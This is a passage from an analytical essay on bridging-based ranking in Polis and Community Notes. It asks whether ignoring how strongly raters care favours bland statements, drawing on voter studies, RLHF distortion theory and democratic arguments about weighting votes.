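Alvarez and Morrier (2025), in *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?*, surveyed 2,109 registered US voters just after the 2022 midterm elections. Respondents gave their views on 19 policy proposals, then chose six times between two invented candidates for Congress. Each candidate had randomly assigned positions on two proposals, so a voter sometimes had to give up one issue to get another. Alvarez and Morrier measured a proposal's importance by how much more likely people were to choose a candidate who shared their view of it than one who took the opposite view.

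They compared this with two kinds of polarization. One was how evenly a proposal split the public, measured by the chance that two random voters with an opinion on it would agree. The other was how well a voter's party predicted their position, on a scale where zero means not at all. Six of the proposals show how differently these can combine:

| Proposal | Chance that two voters agree | Link with party | Importance (percentage points) |
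|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee abortion rights in federal law | 0.52 | 0.157 | 35.4 |
| Reduce Social Security benefits | 0.70 | 0.008 | 30.9 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 0.55 | 0.121 | 28.2 |
| Plant a trillion trees | 0.86 | 0.019 | 25.8 |
| Reduce defence spending | 0.50 | 0.064 | 23.9 |
| Cut the top income tax rate to 35% | 0.54 | 0.023 | 14.1 |

Across all 19 proposals, those with a stronger link to party tended to be more important to voters (a correlation of 0.58). Importance had no significant relationship with how evenly the public was split, though the split varied little between proposals, which would make a relationship hard to find. Still, voters were split on defence and taxes, and neither did much to decide their choice of candidate, so both are clear exceptions to the idea that people care most about whatever divides them.

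The link with party is more relevant here because the main line of disagreement in Community Notes usually follows US party politics. So the study gives some support to the worry that bridging will tend to pass over what Americans care about most. But the correlation is far from perfect, and Social Security is an exception. Its 0.70 chance of agreement implies that about 82 per cent of people with a view were on the same side. Party made almost no difference, yet the issue mattered to people about as much as gun control did. A bridging ranking should rank a statement like that highly, even though it isn't bland.

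The study can't show whether parties fight over issues that voters already care about or voters come to care about issues because parties fight over them. Some respondents may also have used the positions to guess each candidate's party. The 19 proposals are a small sample, and five of them are about climate change.

Another result suggests that Polis may have some accidental protection against unimportant statements. The less important a proposal was, the more people called themselves neutral on it (a correlation of −0.86). Judging by the published figures, about 48 per cent were neutral on the tax cut and about 9 per cent on abortion. If neutral people press "pass" on Polis, they lower a statement's score just as opponents do, so a proposal that half the participants are neutral on can't get much above 50 per cent approval. The protection fails for statements that people approve without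 caring about them, like the brake checks, or if uninterested participants leave without voting.

Even where these rankings do favour bland statements over contested ones that matter, ignoring how strongly raters care may not be the cause, since asking both sides of the abortion debate how much they care would not bring them to agree.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compared an item's rank with raters' own reports of how much it mattered to them. The Polis studies have votes but no measure of importance. Alvarez and Morrier do measure importance, but they have no bridging ranking to compare it with. The figures on Community Notes use a note's topic as a stand-in for its importance, which is a rough guide because a note that corrects the date of a speech about immigration may matter to hardly anyone.

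The organisers of a Polis consultation could test directly whether bridging favours bland statements. After each vote, they could ask participants how much the statement matters to them, and keep the answers out of the score. They could then compare the ten statements with the highest consensus scores with the ten that have the most approvals overall. If supporters cared less about the first list, that would be a drawback of bridging. Ranking the statements again with the answers included would show how much of that gap came from leaving intensity out.

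In June 2025, X announced a test that could produce something similar for ordinary posts. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), the test would begin with a very small number of Community Notes volunteers in the United States. X would choose posts using early "like" signals and ask the volunteers about them, to develop an open-source algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later help it "spotlight" posts liked by people who normally disagree.

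Engadget's *X tests... centrism* lists "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" and "it doesn't interest me" among the possible answers. These don't measure intensity on a scale, but they would let X distinguish a post that both sides find meaningful from one that both sides merely find amusing, which a plain count of likes can't do. One weakness is that X chooses which posts to ask about by their early likes, so a post that matters to many people but is unpleasant to read may never collect enough likes to be chosen.

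## What changes when bridging is used to choose AI outputs?

Bridging scores have begun to influence what AI systems write. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, trained an experimental model on principles it chose using Polis votes. Researchers at X and several universities have proposed using a bridging score as the reward for training models to write Community Notes. These scores also leave out how strongly raters care, and the omission can matter more in training because a reward affects everything the model writes afterwards, while a ranking only reorders what people have already written.

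### Principles for a chatbot

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed rules on a modified version of Polis and voted agree, disagree or pass on each other's proposals. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

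The team ranked these statements by group-informed consensus and kept the top ones until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles it used to train Claude. The cut-off score was 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement needed at least 72 per cent approval in each, or about 85 per cent if both supported it equally. This is a much higher bar than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule.

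The votes didn't record intensity, and later steps removed more detail. A statement that scored 0.73 counted the same in the constitution as one that scored 0.96. Huang and colleagues considered using the scores to decide how often each principle came up in training, but used a simple cut-off instead. They also merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Merging them seems fair, since nobody had read all the earlier submissions, but repetition is one of the few ways Polis participants can show that something matters to many of them.

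The lack of information about intensity probably matters most when principles conflict. The public's constitution calls for clear and concise answers, and also for balanced information that reflects all sides. The votes show that people wanted both, but not which they would rather give up. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

It isn't clear that the result was bland. The team trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The public's model declined to give opinions on political survey questions more often than the second model did. But when the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The team didn't train a model on the principles with the most votes overall,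 so the experiment can't show what bridging contributed. Participants mostly agreed with one another, so a plain vote count might well have produced a similar list.

### Joint statements

In the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, a language model wrote the final statements from ones selected by bridging. Konya and colleagues applied both the minimum rule and the Community Notes model to votes of agree or disagree. With the Community Notes model, they kept statements whose viewpoint factor was close to 0 and whose intercept was close to 2, so a statement could be excluded for leaning to one side or for lacking general support. A GPT-4 model then merged and reworded the selected statements, and local language experts reviewed the results.

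Only then did participants get to express more than a direction. They rated each finished statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements against one another. The headline figure counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as the same, but the rankings preserved some of the difference. These are the results for the five demands to world leaders:

| Demand | Lowest agreement in any group | Dowdall score | Final rank |
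|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 | 2 |
| International fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% | 0.29 | 4 |
| Coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 0.31 | 5 |

The Dowdall score gives a statement one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on, then averages the points with equal weight for each group. A score of 0.88 means that at least 76 per cent of participants, weighted in this way, put the ceasefire first. (The final rank comes from a separate method that repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places.)

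The ceasefire came fourth of the five demands by lowest agreement. With about 120 participants, a gap of one or two percentage points means little, so the agreement figures barely separate the demands. The rankings show that one of them mattered far more than the rest. Participants ranked the statements "in order of agreement", which isn't quite the same as importance, though Konya and colleagues treat the result as a guide to priorities. The ranking also took place after the bridging step, so it couldn't restore any statement that step had removed.

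A demand for a ceasefire in the middle of a war is hardly bland, but Konya and colleagues warn that methods based only on agreement may have "a natural bias towards anodyne statements", because people agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones. Letting participants record how much they care wouldn't make specific statements easier to agree on.

They suggest that a model could also draft new compromises for participants to criticise and refine. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built such a system, the Habermas Machine, which aggregates rankings of the drafts. A ranking can show which of two drafts a person prefers when they would approve both, but not by how much.

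A finer scale doesn't necessarily measure how strongly raters care either. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), AI agents that stand in for lawmakers compare a draft bridging statement with their own earlier positions. Each agent lists what the draft gets right, leaves out and distorts, then gives its overall verdict in a sentence. Software converts that sentence into an unrounded rating from 1 to 5. The rating measures how well the draft represents the agent's position, so a draft could get a 5 for accurately representing a position that the lawmaker hardly cares about.

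### Training models to write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) contains the proposal closest to training directly on a bridging score. It adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that score well on a prediction of what people prefer. In the adapted version, a second model predicts how various types of users would rate a draft note. Software calculates the intercept the note would get from those ratings, which becomes the writing model's reward. The ratings use the usual three options, so the reward can't reflect how much a correction matters to anyone.

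Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only on this score would quickly converge on a "safe, bland optimum". They suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style, framing or research. That might produce more varied notes, but an original note can still correct a trivial error.

A system can also use such predictions without training the writer on them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) describes Supernotes, an earlier system that combines existing notes into new ones and scores the results with a model trained to predict helpfulness.

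One AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). It uses two writing models, one of which has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues describe that training in general terms, so it may or may not resemble the reward that Li and colleagues proposed.

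The rest of the system pushes in the same direction. One model picks posts that seem likely to get a displayed note, others filter the drafts, and another deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit according to its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{helpful}-\text{not helpful}}{\text{all notes}}$$

Here "helpful" and "not helpful" count the notes that received each label, and the total leaves out unlabelled notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, while 20 per cent allows 500. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displays notes on scams about four times as often as notes on immigration. If AI writers get roughly similar results, the allowance rewards them for avoiding immigration, however good their notes on it would be.

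User demand affects which posts get a note, but not how X scores the note. Posts reach the AI writers because users ask for a note or otherwise question the post, and the Community Writer accepts drafts more readily when more people have done so. Asking takes some effort, so the requests are a rough sign of how much people want a correction.

Some evidence also suggests that notes can appeal to both sides without becoming empty. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones, using 108,169 ratings. People on the left, on the right and in the middle all rated the AI notes higher on average. Their tags suggested that the AI notes used more neutral language and had more substance because they cited better sources.

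The advantage was smaller among some of the more partisan raters. In Li and Bakker's main model, an AI note gains this much on the scale from 0 to 1 from a rater with viewpoint factor $f$:

$$0.104-0.087f-0.190f^2$$

That is about 0.10 for a rater in the middle or on the left (−0.5), but only 0.01 for one on the right (+0.5). These raters aren't necessarily the ones who care most. The writer also used searches, prompts and quality filters, so its success doesn't show what would happen to a model trained to maximise the bridging score.

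### A question about a dying parent

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether to agree to a feeding tube for their dying father. A hedged answer says that families differ and suggests talking to the doctors. A specific answer recommends against the tube, explains what comfort care would involve and lists what to arrange this week. The raters form two equal-sized groups that usually disagree about end-of-life care. The hedged answer gets 80 per cent approval in both groups, while the specific answer gets 90 per cent in one and 40 per cent in the other. Polis multiplies the two approval rates, so the hedged answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the specific answer scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

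If these were posts in a ranked list, the hedge would come first and the specific answer second, and a reader who needed the specific one could scroll down to it. Training works differently. A common method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

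where $R(y)$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave each answer half the time and $\lambda$ is 0.1, it now gives the hedge 94 per cent of the time. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the figure is 99.6 per cent. The person asking sees only one answer, and probably won't know that the other existed.

The model can also produce answers other than these two. If it generates a vaguer version that gets 85 per cent approval in both groups, the reward rises to 0.72 and training shifts the model towards that version. Training can therefore produce platitudes that nobody has written yet, which a ranking of existing text cannot do.

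The hedge may still be the better answer for some people. Families differ, and 60 per cent of one group didn't approve of the specific advice, perhaps for good reasons. But many people who ask the question are facing the decision, and few of those who rate answers in advance are. The reward counts every rater equally, so it can't reflect how much more the answer matters to those few.

### Turning grades into pairs

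Some datasets for training AI record more than which response a person preferred. In PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues (2024), people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. But RLHF usually learns from pairs of responses, labeled only with which one the person preferred. Converting scores into pairs discards most of the information the scores add.

Suppose the father's daughter and another rater both score the two answers:

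| | Hedged answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter's score | 30 | 95 |
| Other rater's score | 71 | 70 |
| Average score | 50.5 | 82.5 |
| Wins as a pair | 1 | 1 |
| Approvals, if 25 or more counts | 2 | 2 |
| Approvals, if 50 or more counts | 1 | 2 |
| Approvals, if 75 or more counts | 0 | 1 |

Pairwise comparisons count the daughter's 65-point preference and the other rater's one-point preference equally, so the two cancel out. Approvals can preserve some of the difference in strength, but only if the developer sets the threshold between the daughter's two scores and not between the other rater's.

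Keeping the grades wouldn't fully solve the problem. A score of 95 means the rater thinks the answer is excellent, but someone with no dying relative might give it the same score. Some people also score everything above 90, so a gap of ten points may mean more from one rater than from another.

### How much can training on comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the idea of distortion to this kind of training. They ask how much better off users would be, on average, if developers knew exactly how much everyone valued each answer. Values run from 0 to 1, and people make mistakes when they compare answers. A person with values $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ prefers $x$ with probability

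$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. Someone who values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0 chooses $x$ 73 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 1, and 99 per cent when $\beta$ is 5.

The mistakes are useful because people make fewer of them when they care more about the difference. People who barely care choose almost at random, so across many users a strong preference shifts the totals more than a weak one. This signal of intensity is imperfect because it levels off. Once somebody chooses the same answer 99 per cent of the time, caring even more can hardly change their choices.

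Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user compares only one pair, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, 2.53 when it is 5 and 5.00 when it is 10.

The proof uses a small minority that cares a great deal. With $\beta$ at 5, suppose 19.9 per cent of users get a value of 1 from answer $a$ and 0 from every other answer. The remaining users get 0 from $a$ and 0.1 from each other answer. The minority chooses $a$ almost every time, and the majority rejects it only slightly more often than not, so $a$ wins half of its comparisons. Every other answer also wins half, so the comparison data can't be used to identify $a$. Yet the average value of $a$ is 0.199, while that of each other answer is 0.080, so choosing $a$ gives about 2.5 times the average value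 of guessing among many answers.

Some methods do worse than this limit. RLHF fits a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons, as if they came from one typical user. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. For large $\beta$, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | Free to choose any answers | Must stay close to the original model |
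|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| NLHF | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

If the method for choosing which pairs to compare is unfavourable, RLHF's distortion in the last column has no upper limit, even for a fixed $\beta$. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

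In at least one of its worst cases, RLHF gives an intense minority too much influence rather than too little. In the example behind the exponential result, most comparisons involve a third answer that the trained model can hardly ever give. A tiny minority loves answer $b$, and the majority gets a little value from answer $a$. Because $b$ does slightly better than $a$ against the third answer, RLHF gives almost all its weight to $b$, although $a$ has a far higher average value.

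These are worst cases, and measured losses can be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and reduced them to one comparison per person. The coffee a person had rated higher always won, so the comparisons didn't show how strongly people preferred it, and the theory guaranteed nothing. The researchers then used held-back ratings to measure how satisfied people would be with the coffees each method chose.

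NLHF's distortion averaged 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, so that group got about 78 per cent of the satisfaction its own best mix of coffees would have given it. Serving all four coffees equally often, with no learning, gave a lower distortion of 1.12. NLHF raised overall satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. Much of that loss probably comes from serving everyone the same mix, because a method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced distortion to 1.08 while still learning from one comparison per person.

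### Which part of the loss comes from bridging?

None of these losses depends on bridging. The limit that Gölz and colleagues proved applies to any method that learns from one comparison per user. Bridging methods usually need several votes from each person to find out who tends to disagree. When each user makes more than one comparison, the proof covers only methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer head-to-head. Bridging can choose such an answer, as the Polis score did when it ranked a statement with 70 per cent support above one with 90 per cent.

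The feeding-tube case shows how to separate the two losses. Bridging didn't cause the choice of the hedge, because a plain count also prefers it, by 80 per cent to 65. The specific answer has 90 per cent approval in one group and 40 per cent in the other. The hedge beats it under the Polis product if more than 60 per cent of each group approve the hedge, and under a plain count if more than 65 per cent do, so the two rules disagree only when the hedge's approval is between 60 and 65 per cent. Under the minimum rule the hedge needs more than 40 per cent, so bridging changes the choice between 40 and 65 per cent, a range five times as wide.

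Suppose there are 100 raters, and five of those who approve the specific answer are facing the decision themselves. Each of those five gains ten units of welfare from it. In all other cases, a rater gains one unit from an answer they approve and loses one from an answer they don't. The specific answer's total welfare is then 75 units.

| Hedge's approval in each group | Hedge's total | Plain count picks | Product picks | Loss from using approvals | Extra loss from bridging |
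|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | hedge | hedge | 15 | 0 |
| 62% | 24 | specific | hedge | 0 | 51 |
| 56% | 12 | specific | specific | 0 | 0 |

Bridging can also prevent a loss. If five of the specific answer's opponents lose ten units each and its supporters gain only one each, its total is −15. In the middle row, the product then selects the hedge, which is 39 units better than the answer the plain count selects.

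The table assumes that the system picks one answer. In training, the size of the gap between the answers' rewards matters as well as their order. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and the hedge at 80 per cent approval, the model hedges 82 per cent of the time under a plain approval reward and 94 per cent under the product. Bridging can therefore make a model hedge more even when both rewards favour the same answer. A developer could offset this by choosing a larger $\lambda$.

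Bridging also seems less necessary in a private conversation. Everyone who sees a post on X sees the same note, and a joint letter needs one text that all its signatories can accept, but two families who ask about a feeding tube don't need the same answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to present a range of reasonable answers instead of settling on one. For the feeding tube, the model could explain in detail what would happen with it and without it, which would give the family information they could act on whichever way they lean.

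## Should strength of feeling count at all?

Ignoring strength of feeling is a flaw only if it should affect the ranking. There are serious arguments that it should not, some of which are much stronger for Community Notes than for Polis. Several of them count against weighting votes by how strongly raters feel, but not against weighting votes by how much raters have at stake.

### One person, one vote

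The simplest defence of ignoring strength of feeling is that everyone's vote should count the same. Estlund, in *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, calls this an article of faith in contemporary democracies and points out that it rules out government by the supposedly wiser or more competent. According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely regard equal weight for each person's opinion as the defining feature of democracy. On this view, the campaigner for the late bus would have no better claim to decide the matter than the student who barely cares about it.

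But a ballot can record how strongly raters feel and still treat them equally. A formula can give extra weight to every strongly felt vote, whoever casts it, and still meet the condition that Blair and colleagues connect with "one person, one vote."

Polis already gives members of small opinion groups more influence over the result than members of large ones, so it doesn't meet a stricter standard of equality that would give every voter the same influence. Someone who accepts this for the sake of bridging can't consistently reject intensity weights for making influence unequal.

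The principle of one person, one vote may not have to rest on equality. Bengtson argues in *Having Enough of a Say* that if the idea of an equal say justifies it, so does the idea that everyone should have enough of a say. The second idea would, in principle, allow some people to have more say than others.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose replacing equality with the principle that power "should be proportional to individual stakes". They regard equal votes as a special case, suitable for national elections, where everyone has roughly comparable stakes. Elsewhere, unequal weights are already normal. People in the next town have zero weight in a town's elections, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that when stakes differ greatly, equal power is itself disrespectful, because it subjects people with a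 lot to lose to the will of people who are hardly affected.

They support the principle with a short theorem. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves person $i$'s interests, and let $f$ be a function that can give extra importance to gains and losses among the worst off. When the choice is between $x$ and $y$, person $i$'s vote gets the weight

$$w_i(x,y)=\big|f(I_i(x))-f(I_i(y))\big|$$

If everyone votes for their own interests, the total weight behind $x$ minus the total weight behind $y$ equals $\sum_i f(I_i(x))-\sum_i f(I_i(y))$, so the option with the higher sum always wins. If $f$ gives no extra importance to the worst off, the proposal to skip the dialysis clinic would lose by 500 to 95, because the five patients would have a weight of 100 each and the other 95 residents a weight of 1 each. If $f$ is instead a square root, a fall from 2 to 1 in someone's interests carries about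 2.6 times the weight of a fall from 10 to 9.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even someone who knew these weights would still need a vote to find the best option, because the weights show how much a decision affects people but not which option they prefer. A council may know that the night bus timetable matters a great deal to wheelchair users without knowing which of two timetables they would prefer.

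The principle is hard to apply in practice because the weights have to be worked out separately for each pair of options. A consultation with 50 statements would need 1,225 weights for every participant. Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer the principle as a guideline, not a ready-made method. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby defend a different criterion for weighting votes and argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's is open to serious objections.

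The principle also helps only some of the people whom bridging overlooks. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to earn extra power. The cleaner's vote about the late bus would count for more, but the campaigner's would not.

Equal votes can still reflect strength of feeling through turnout, because people with little at stake are less likely to vote. Suppose 40 per cent of voters have a lot at stake and the other 60 per cent, who oppose them, have very little. If everyone in the smaller group votes but more than a third of the larger group doesn't, the smaller group wins. Bridging mostly removes this correction, because it uses each camp's average rating rather than the number of its members who rate.

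### Judging and wanting

A better defence of Community Notes is that a rating is evidence about a note, not a share of power. If a note says that the council estimates the cost of the late bus at £5 per household, the neighbour's anger about the engines has no bearing on whether the council's document gives that figure.

There is a standard result about how to weight votes of this kind. Suppose that raters all want the right answer to a yes-or-no question, make their mistakes independently, and start with no reason to expect one answer over the other. The best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is

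$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A person who is right 80 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, and one who does no better than chance gets zero, regardless of how much they care. Brighouse and Fleurbaey generally reject extra votes for experts, but accept that they may be reasonable in this special case, where people share the same interests and differ only in what they know. The proposal by Goyal and colleagues to give more weight to raters who track quality well also applies to this case.

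Intensity could still be useful indirectly if people who care more also know more, and to some extent they do. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) linked surveys of 2,567 Americans to their posts from 2019 to 2021, and found that people who posted more hostile political material tended to be more interested in politics and to know more about it. But the paper also cites research showing that politically engaged people were less critical of arguments they already agreed with, and that knowledge made this bias worse. If knowledge and bias increase together, a passionate rater may be no more accurate than a bored one. X can judge raters' accuracy more directly from their records than from their passion.

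So the case for ignoring strength of feeling is strong when the question is whether a factual note is accurate. It is a little weaker when the question is whether the note deserves to appear, since a correction to the date of a speech may be just as accurate as a warning about a fake investment scheme but much less useful. Even then, the note's usefulness depends on how much readers stand to lose, which the raters' own feelings may not reveal.

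The defence mostly fails for policy statements. "Keep the accessible night bus" isn't true or false, and the people who agree with it may simply be saying what they want. Many Polis consultations mix policy statements with factual claims, and Polis handles votes on both in the same way. In Seattle, participants voted on a prediction that customers would have to pay more and on a demand that no business should pay less than a livable wage. How much somebody cares about wages is irrelevant to whether prices will rise, but it may well be relevant to what the city should do.

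A defender could reply that people can vote impartially, for what would be good for the town. If the 95 residents who would save three minutes thought about the dialysis patients, most of them would presumably vote against skipping the clinic, and the patients' stake would affect the result without anyone measuring it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see no problem with people voting for the social good. But this works only if the residents know that the patients exist and keep them in mind while voting on dozens of statements.

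An AI answer about a feeding tube raises both kinds of question. Raters, especially doctors, can be right or wrong about what comfort care involves. Whether the family should agree to the tube depends partly on values, and a rater who prefers the hedged answer may be expressing little more than taste. The dying father has the most at stake but doesn't rate anything. When someone can't exercise their share of power, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give it to a trustee, whoever is most likely to take proper account of that person's interests. A reward that averages strangers' approval includes no such trustee.

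### Can anyone compare two people's feelings?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He thought the comparisons people routinely make were value judgements and had no place in economic science. Kenneth Arrow took a similar position in 1951 and built the modern theory of social choice on rankings alone. If they were right, there is no justification for adding up different people's ratings of their feelings on a scale from 1 to 10.

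*The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) begins with a case in which refusing to compare how strongly people feel looks too strict. Two couples are deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr Smith is tired and can't face a game of bridge. It would be odd for the others to insist they couldn't know whether he cared more than they did. But they can see that he is tired and presumably know him fairly well, while participants in an online consultation have neither advantage.

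John Harsanyi, another economist, argued in the 1950s that we compare people by imagining ourselves with both their circumstances and their tastes. On his account, these comparisons have correct answers, though our estimates may be poor because we know too little about other people.

Amartya Sen added in 1970 that a comparison can be very rough and still settle the matter. Suppose that nobody knows how to convert the dialysis patients' losses into the units used for everyone else. If one of their units is worth $c$ of the others', the total welfare from skipping the clinic is

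$$W=95-500c$$

This total is negative whenever $c$ is above 0.19. A sceptic could divide the patients' losses by five and the proposal would still do more harm than good. If the patients lost only 20 units each, the total would be $95-100c$, and a small change in $c$ could reverse the answer. Because comparing people is difficult, we shouldn't rely on small differences in reported intensity, but that difficulty doesn't justify ignoring enormous ones.

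Leaving intensity out doesn't avoid comparisons between people either, if the count of approvals is then treated as a measure of welfare. That assumes every vote is worth one unit, so that a patient's loss of dialysis equals a passenger's loss of three minutes, which is rather implausible. An organiser who reports that 95 people agreed and five disagreed makes no such comparison unless they also conclude that the town would be better off.

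The Polis product avoids part of this problem. If we treat each group's approval rate as its welfare and ignore the small correction terms, multiplying one group's numbers by ten multiplies every statement's score by ten and leaves the order unchanged. Its ranking therefore doesn't depend on how the two groups' units of welfare compare, whereas the minimum rule's ranking does, because the same change can alter which group has the lower number. Both formulas, however, count all votes within a group equally.

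### The temptation to exaggerate

Suppose these difficulties are manageable, and the city asks residents to rate from 1 to 10 how much the night bus matters to them. It adds up the supporters' numbers, subtracts the opponents' and keeps the bus if the result is positive. Ten of the 51 supporters are the wheelchair users, who honestly answer 10. For everyone else, the honest answer is 1.

| What people report | Supporters' total | Opponents' total | Result |
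|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 141 | 49 | +92 |
| Only the opponents exaggerate, to 10 | 141 | 490 | −349 |
| Everyone reports 10 | 510 | 490 | +20 |

If everyone exaggerates how strongly they feel, the city's decision again comes down to 51 votes against 49. The harm is greatest when only some people exaggerate, because they then gain influence over those who answer honestly. A plain vote for or against the bus avoids this problem, since nobody can gain by voting against the side they prefer. That is probably the best argument for leaving intensity off the ballot.

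People often support this argument with a theorem from the philosopher Allan Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). The theorem covers any scheme that turns people's actions, such as ranking options, grading them or spending credits on them, into an outcome without using chance. A strategy is dominant for a voter if it serves that voter's aims at least as well as any other strategy, whatever everybody else does. Gibbard proved that when at least three outcomes are possible, a scheme can always give everyone a dominant strategy only if one person dictates the outcome. Under any other such scheme, the best way to vote sometimes depends on what other people do.

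So no system of grades can remove the reason to vote tactically, but the theorem also applies to ballots that don't record intensity. A consultation with three statements, any of which could finish first, has three possible outcomes, which is enough for the theorem to apply. Somebody who wants bus changes explained better, but cares far more about the night bus, could vote "disagree" on the first to help the second. They would be lying about the direction of one preference because the ballot gives them no honest way to express the strength of another. Polis also gives people a reason to vote like the smaller opinion group, since they may be placed in it and gain extra influence.

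The theorem also doesn't show how often people misreport their views, or how much harm this does. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, uses "manipulation" as a technical term for misreporting one's preferences for strategic reasons, and in this literature the word doesn't imply bad faith.

Gibbard's theorem does not apply to the night bus example, because the example has only two outcomes. Everyone there has a dominant strategy, which is to report 10 whatever they feel. The theorem is about whether voters can know their best strategy without guessing what others will do, and a voter who knows this can still benefit from lying. The case against self-reported intensity therefore has to rest on the incentive to exaggerate, which would exist without the theorem.

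Designers can weaken that incentive. They can make stronger votes use up more of a voter's budget, as quadratic voting does, or use the middle grade, which a voter already above or below it can't shift by giving a more extreme grade. They can also let somebody other than the voter set the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, a weighted majority vote between two options is no easier to manipulate than an ordinary one. Residents would then have a reason to overstate their stakes to whoever sets the weights. But an official can check a claim to have an appointment at the dialysis clinic, unlike a claim about how strongly somebody feels.

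### Bridging as a correction for outrage

The remaining defence of ignoring intensity is that bridging is meant to counter engagement-based ranking, which already rewards strong feeling. A bridging score that counted intensity might reward the same anger.

There is good evidence that engagement ranking can amplify anger. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed considerably more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Across all political tweets, the algorithm's selection also left readers feeling worse about the other side.

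Other work suggests how this might build up. In controlled experiments, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that rewarding engagement in personalised rankings increased both polarization and the consumption of extreme material. Hostile users are also more active, and a ranking trained on people's actions will tend to be influenced more by those who act more often. Rasmussen and colleagues estimated that a user of average hostility made about 420 posts during their study and had roughly 220 followers, while one who was 1.5 standard deviations more hostile made about 900 posts and had roughly 370 followers.

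Some evidence, however, suggests that an engagement ranking may favour political posts in general without favouring the angriest ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and adding such posts cooled them by 2.5 degrees. But those posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, though both kinds got more than other posts.

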